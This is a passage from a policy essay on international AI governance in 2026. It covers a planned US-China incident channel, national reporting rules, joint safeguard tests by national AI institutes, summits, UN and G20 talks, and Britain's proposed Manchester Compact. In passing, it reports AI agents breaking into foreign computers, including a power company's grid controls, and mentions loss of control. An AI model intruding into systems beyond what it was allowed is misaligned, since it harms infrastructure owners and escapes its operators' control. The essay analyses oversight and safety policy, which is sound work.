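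*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust among the obstacles to the channel. One reason for mistrust is that a government could lie through it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials in the case above think there is a 30 per cent chance the intrusion was deliberate. They expect a government to deny responsibility after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. A denial would then lower their estimate only to 22 per cent.

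A list of computers that the victim has missed is better evidence, because an attacker that shared it would risk losing access to them. Suppose officials expect such a list after 90 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks. The chance of an attack followed by a list is 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03, and the chance of an accident followed by a list is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. Once the list arrives and proves correct, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is 0.03 ÷ 0.66, or about 5 per cent. An attacker could still list some of the computers to protect its access to the rest.

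Silence is dangerous because, on the same numbers, the estimate rises from 30 to 79 per cent if no list arrives. A working channel therefore makes silence more alarming, even though the other side may have nobody on duty. Daily test messages would help officials tell a broken line from a refusal to answer, but they would not prevent a government from ignoring the line over an unrelated quarrel, as China's defence ministry did when it refused a call about the balloon in 2023.

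Too many messages can be as harmful as too few. Companies' monitors already flag far more activity than people can read. If the American desk passed on every suspicious record, its Chinese counterpart would soon stop treating the messages as urgent. Criminals could also make an intrusion look like the work of a foreign developer. It would help to separate urgent messages from routine ones and to let either desk withdraw a warning without embarrassment.

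A message could also expose a flaw that nobody has fixed. If the Chinese desk explained how the agent got into the power company, American intelligence could use the same flaw elsewhere in China. American officials would have a similar worry about describing flaws to China. A 2021 Chinese rule requires technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that these reports reach China's main civilian intelligence agency. The US government has kept flaws secret too. The National Security Agency reportedly used the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack for years before its hacking tools leaked.

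Leaving the flaw out of the message solves only part of the problem. In the invented case, the developer's records show how the agent got in and contain the map of the grid controls. American intelligence would want those records. The developer could delete the map at China's request, but Chinese officials could not confirm that it had destroyed every copy.

### The reporting rules behind the channel

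A government cannot warn a rival about an incident that its own developer has not reported. Al-Sayed therefore considers it pointless to apply the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center model to AI unless states regulate AI companies. The center carries messages about weapons that governments own, but private companies build frontier AI. Karson and Koh agree that both countries' reporting systems are underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel anyway because the work will take time and the risks are growing quickly.

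Al-Sayed's argument is strongest for warnings from the country where the developer is based. Questions from the victim's side depend less on reporting rules, because the staff at the desk that receives one know that something has happened and can start calling companies. If reporting rules are weak, the channel would therefore be useful mainly after a victim had noticed the intrusion, which several victims in 2026 never did.

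American reporting rules are patchy. Congress has not passed a law to back the Super Intelligence Force's October demand for incident reports. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It covers loss of control only when someone dies or is hurt, so the power company case would probably not qualify. A 2022 federal law provides for infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it covers the victims of an attack, not the developer of the agent.

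China's rules require faster reporting, but they too were designed mainly for victims. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. It is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had broken into a computer abroad. According to Karson and Koh, China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, which at least gives officials a reason to prepare for AI incidents.

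For the channel to carry early warnings, both countries would need a narrower and faster rule. A developer that found its agent in somebody else's system would have to tell its own government within about an hour, even if the system was abroad or the cause was still unknown. Cloud companies would similarly have to identify a customer when the desk asked. Developers would have less reason to delay if regulators could not fine them for what they disclosed in that first report. They should still be liable for the damage, because companies could otherwise use the channel to avoid responsibility for it.

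## What can talks among many governments add?

The planned channel between Washington and Beijing would not include Germany or Australia, the countries affected in the two cases in 2026 in which AI agents certainly crossed a border. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist García Herrero (2026) places Europe in an "N-2" group, meaning everyone except the two AI powers. Countries in this group can be heard only in larger forums, and there are four main kinds.

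| Forum | Who takes part | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Three joint tests and a guide to testing |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, and far more since | Declarations, promises by companies and a scientific report |
| United Nations | All member states | A preliminary scientific report and a two-day dialogue |
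| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | A ministers' statement in favour of flexible rules |

### Joint tests by national institutes

The institutes' network is the smallest of the four and has done the most practical work. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had already dropped "safety" from its own center's name, so the network's new name may have made it easier for the Americans to stay.

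The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first joint test in October and November 2024 to learn how much a result depends on the tester. American, British and Singaporean teams examined one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, using public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, none of which are dangerous subjects. The three teams met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. A short length limit can cut off a correct solution before the model reaches the final figure, so the model fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. Governments would have to agree on such settings before they could agree on a limit that depends on a test score.

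Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in English and nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI models that graded responses alongside people. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could therefore miss weaknesses that affect Kiswahili-speaking users in Kenya.

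The third exercise, on AI agents, had two parts. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led work on cyberattacks. The network published the results in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages and two others judged their behaviour. People then checked the agents' behaviour with the AI judges' verdicts in view, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). This may have inflated the agreement between people and AI judges. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in the models' scores.

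*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who does what in these exercises, found that automated judging of agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the test of agents, it designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which only one other non-lead member did. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design of that test, only Kenya ran no models. It is unclear whether Kenya lacked the computers or agreed to this division of labour. Either way, it gained a say in what the network tests but got less practice in testing.

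The United States helped run the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two. China has not taken part in any of them.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for independent testers who use existing tests with automatic grading. It tells them to decide what they are measuring before they start, compare a sample of automatic grades with human ones, and record every change they make to a test. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people do harmful things, tests of how a model tends to behave, and advice on interpreting results. The guide therefore omits most of what a security official would want to know about AI-assisted weapons or loss of control.

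The network needed twenty months to produce a guide to even the simplest kind of test. Starting with the easier material was still sensible, since ten members had to agree on the text, and they plan to turn to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). After their 2025 meeting in San Diego, members had agreed that testers should state their uncertainty and let others repeat their work, but not on how much to publish, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since proposed being open about methods while keeping dangerous test questions secret.

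### How the summits changed

The summits after Bletchley attracted more signatories as they moved further from its focus on safety. In Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. China did not sign the ministers' statement, but one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 other companies in promising to publish the level of risk at which they would not release a model. These promises were voluntary but more specific than anything the governments had promised at Bletchley.

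The French government devoted much of its AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to investment, jobs and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the summit was about showing commitment to accelerating AI and that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. About 60 countries signed the declaration, including China. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain, which had started the summits at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, also refused, partly because it thought the text did not deal adequately with national security.

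India held the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including both the United States and China. The declaration favoured voluntary cooperation and wider access to AI. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* interprets the difference between Paris and New Delhi as a sign of a growing split over whether AI needs shared rules, with the United States open only to voluntary coordination.

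Each host chose the agenda, and many of the governments that joined later had different priorities from Britain's. A country with few data centres may reasonably care more about access to AI than about a model in California that it cannot inspect. The American position also changed when Trump replaced Biden. The long list of signatories at New Delhi is weak evidence of growing agreement on safety, because the governments had less to disagree about.

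### Agreeing on the facts first

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, hoping to agree on facts before they argued about policy. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition. The governments and organisations on its advisory panel can comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They describe the evidence and where scientists disagree, but do not recommend policies.

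Governments approve the summary of each major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which can take days of argument over single words. A government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to deny it later. Bengio's writers can work faster and more frankly, but no government has to accept what they write. The United States helped advise on the first full edition in January 2025 but is not on the published list of backers for 2026. The report can also fall behind events. The second edition came out in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and before the summer's break-ins, though the writers have published shorter updates between editions.

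In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created its own review body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the February 2026 vote on the panel's members, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew on a preliminary report by the panel. The panel's concerns were wider than those of most security officials, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). These concerns included sexual deepfakes, images of child abuse, the environmental impact of data centres and the lack of reliable ways to evaluate AI agents. The panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and concentrated in companies.

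The Geneva meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing efforts without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica made the most practical suggestion, which was for countries to achieve "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning that their rules would be compatible enough to work together. Chatham House says this could include shared terms, comparable categories of risk and incident reports that other countries can use. If Australia, Germany and the United States had used the same incident report form in 2026, officials could at least have compared the break-ins.

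Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that rival groups of countries could adopt different AI standards and that new global governance bodies could have little real effect. One preliminary report and a two-day meeting are too little to judge the UN effort by. The more immediate problem is that the United States, home to most of the companies the two scientific reviews need to cover, has withheld support from both. Other governments can still use the findings, but American negotiators are free to dispute them.

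### What the G20 can do

The G20 has fewer members than the UN and can't compel any of them, but they include the United States, China and most other large economies. On 1 September 2026, as its innovation ministers began a two-day meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Canada argued for a balance between innovation and safety. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) thought the American request was effective because it concerned procedure. Countries that disagree about rules can keep negotiating, but they have nowhere to do so if they agree not to set up a body.

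The ministers issued a consensus statement the next day, and China's representatives joined it, according to *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The statement supported policies that favour innovation, and *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), in the newsletter Moveable Feed, described it as a call for "flexible" governance. Britain also agreed to the statement, and will now have to persuade the same governments to go further.

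Prime Minister Andy Burnham has an encouraging precedent. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, used the role to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash, as Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, notes. At the G20's London summit in April 2009, leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's banks and markets. The board still does useful work. Around the beginning of September, its chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyberattacks were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

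But in 2009 every government in the talks was losing money, and voters wanted action. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026), argue that fast progress on AI may likewise become possible only after a crisis. Relying on a crisis would be a terrible plan, since some disasters can't be reversed, but governments can prepare for one. The report recommends diplomatic back-channels, networks of experts and better sharing of information between companies and governments, all of which would be useful even without a crisis.

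### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to prepare an agreement without waiting for a disaster. Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, and he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its year in charge. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails on 30 November.

| Guardrail | What Burnham proposes | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|
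| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Whether this covers armed forces, and models that companies use only internally |
| Openness | Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, the deadline, and which governments receive the report |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage the risks | Who chooses and pays the experts, and whether a developer can refuse them |
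| Public benefit | AI helps science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | What this means for open-weight models |

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards for discussion before the Miami meeting. The announcement came two weeks before the meeting. Enikos reported that Britain's first task at the G20 will be to win agreement on technical standards. This is a good starting point because a standard could replace "quick to report incidents" with a deadline in hours. It could also help governments identify their disagreements before their leaders meet.

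Burnham aims for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepts that governments may have to introduce some safeguards earlier, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A year is little time to negotiate an international agreement, but AI can change a lot in that time, so an annual review of the standards would matter about as much as their first version.

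More importantly, Burnham has not said whether the agreement would bind its members, how anyone would check compliance, or whether Britain would go ahead with a smaller group if the G20 could not agree. He has offered developers the institute's help with evaluations, but that is useful only to developers that want it.

Another weakness is that Britain will be asking other governments to support independent checks that no British law requires of frontier developers. Burnham told MPs that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive legislation. Waiting has a rationale, since a British law might conflict with whatever the G20 agrees. But California and the European Union already have laws on reporting incidents, so a short British one would be unlikely to disrupt the negotiations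 and would show other governments that Burnham was serious.

### What Trump and Xi have offered instead

Eleven days before Burnham set out his plan, Trump spoke about AI to leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports.

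Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, instead reported the phrase as "globalist regulation" in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). "Robust" and "globalist" sound a little alike, so somebody may have misheard. The difference matters to Burnham because a president who opposes robust regulation of any kind would reject strict rules even if Congress wrote them, while one who opposes globalist regulation might accept similar rules if each country adopted its own. Either version rules out a world regulator, but Burnham has not proposed one.

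At the same summit, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported. China has also been building its own institutions. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). No major Western democracy joined. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes WAICO as a way to provide infrastructure and skills to developing countries, separate from the UN's work in Geneva.

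China also promotes its ideas through the UN, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes Russia and India, as The Next Web (2026) reported. In July its internet regulator and planning agency proposed global principles for governing AI agents, with a section on respecting different models of governance. China thus supports shared language on safety while letting each government decide what that language means at home.

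Specialists disagree about how seriously to take this. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments on Xi's July speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI. She was not sure he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers. Chinese officials have also used "control" to refer to political control and cybersecurity. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a real shift in tone, which she linked to Chinese models approaching the frontier. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought WAICO's offer to poorer countries was more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts, but she wanted a wider range of members to join before she was convinced.

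The two governments already support parts of the Manchester guardrails. Xi has endorsed human control, and both governments want incident alerts and examine some models before release. Independent checks would be the hardest guardrail to agree on, because neither government is likely to let foreign experts decide whether its companies are safe. Both governments could sign a text that didn't define "independent," but each could then appoint its own officials and call them independent.

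### Breadth against depth

Agreements among many governments tend to be vague because every member can hold out for weaker wording. Suppose five governments are discussing how soon a developer must report that its AI agent has broken into a foreign computer. Hypothetically, the shortest deadlines they would accept are 1, 2, 7, 30 and 90 days. If everyone has to agree, the deadline is 90 days. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so it would have met that deadline.

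The three strictest governments could instead agree on seven days among themselves, but this achieves little if the frontier developers are in the country that wanted 90. The three could still apply their rule to any company that sells in their markets, as the European Union does. That gives large economies real influence but small ones very little, so it matters more which countries join than how many.

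Rivals have sometimes formed a group to control the spread of a technology. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful purposes, seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London to agree on limits to their sales. The group published its guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. It moved quickly because it included the countries that sold the equipment. Developing countries complained for decades that rich countries were deciding which technology they could buy, and some distrusted the group's rules for that reason.

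A small group on AI would face the same complaint, with more justification. A few exporters could largely control the spread of nuclear technology, but a hospital in Nepal may run the same faulty software as one in Boston and have fewer people to repair it. Nepal's government has no seat in the G20 or the institutes' network. In a wider forum, it could explain what a small country needs from a warning, such as a repair that works on old computers. Governments also have less reason to enforce a standard they had no part in writing, and police in many countries will have to act against people who misuse open-weight models.

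George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states can often achieve deeper cooperation by starting with the most willing members and admitting others later. For AI, a few governments that host developers or large markets could agree on the reporting deadline while the UN worked on common terms and on help for countries that lack testers. Countries that joined later would have to accept rules they did not write. Burnham could reduce this problem by publishing drafts of the Compact and letting countries outside the G20 comment before leaders sign.

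### Can Britain be an honest broker?

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham said in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China and its institute's expertise. There is some evidence for this, since Britain got both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, and Chinese leaders were still praising the Bletchley summit a year later, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. Chatham House said that Britain can also reach many developing countries through the Commonwealth.

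A broker normally needs both sides to see it as neutral, and Britain is not neutral. It is a close military and intelligence ally of the United States. It has also signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, and China has criticised such arrangements as exclusive circles. Its institute depends on American companies for early access to their models, and a White House request interrupted that access in September. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether Britain had first sent a proposal to Washington for approval.

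The United States and China need a go-between less than they did in 2023, since they agreed on an incident channel without British help. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use the G20 to lead on guardrails against loss of control of AI, but needs the support of both countries. Britain must therefore persuade them that they want such a deal before it can broker one.

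Countries outside a rivalry have been more useful to the rivals when they supplied technical work. In 1976, an international disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a group of seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. The group worked out how to share earthquake data and ran worldwide trials of a network for monitoring nuclear tests in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, they based much of its monitoring system on that work. The group survived long periods when Washington and Moscow did not trust each other, and Sweden did not have to persuade them to.

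Britain could do something similar with the network it coordinates. A fourth joint test could examine an open-weight Chinese model such as Kimi K3, include Chinese scientists among the testers, and use public questions that are safe to share. The test would not need any American company's permission, although Washington might object to its own institute taking part. If British, Chinese and Kenyan testers got different scores from the same model, they would have found a problem that negotiators would otherwise discover much later.
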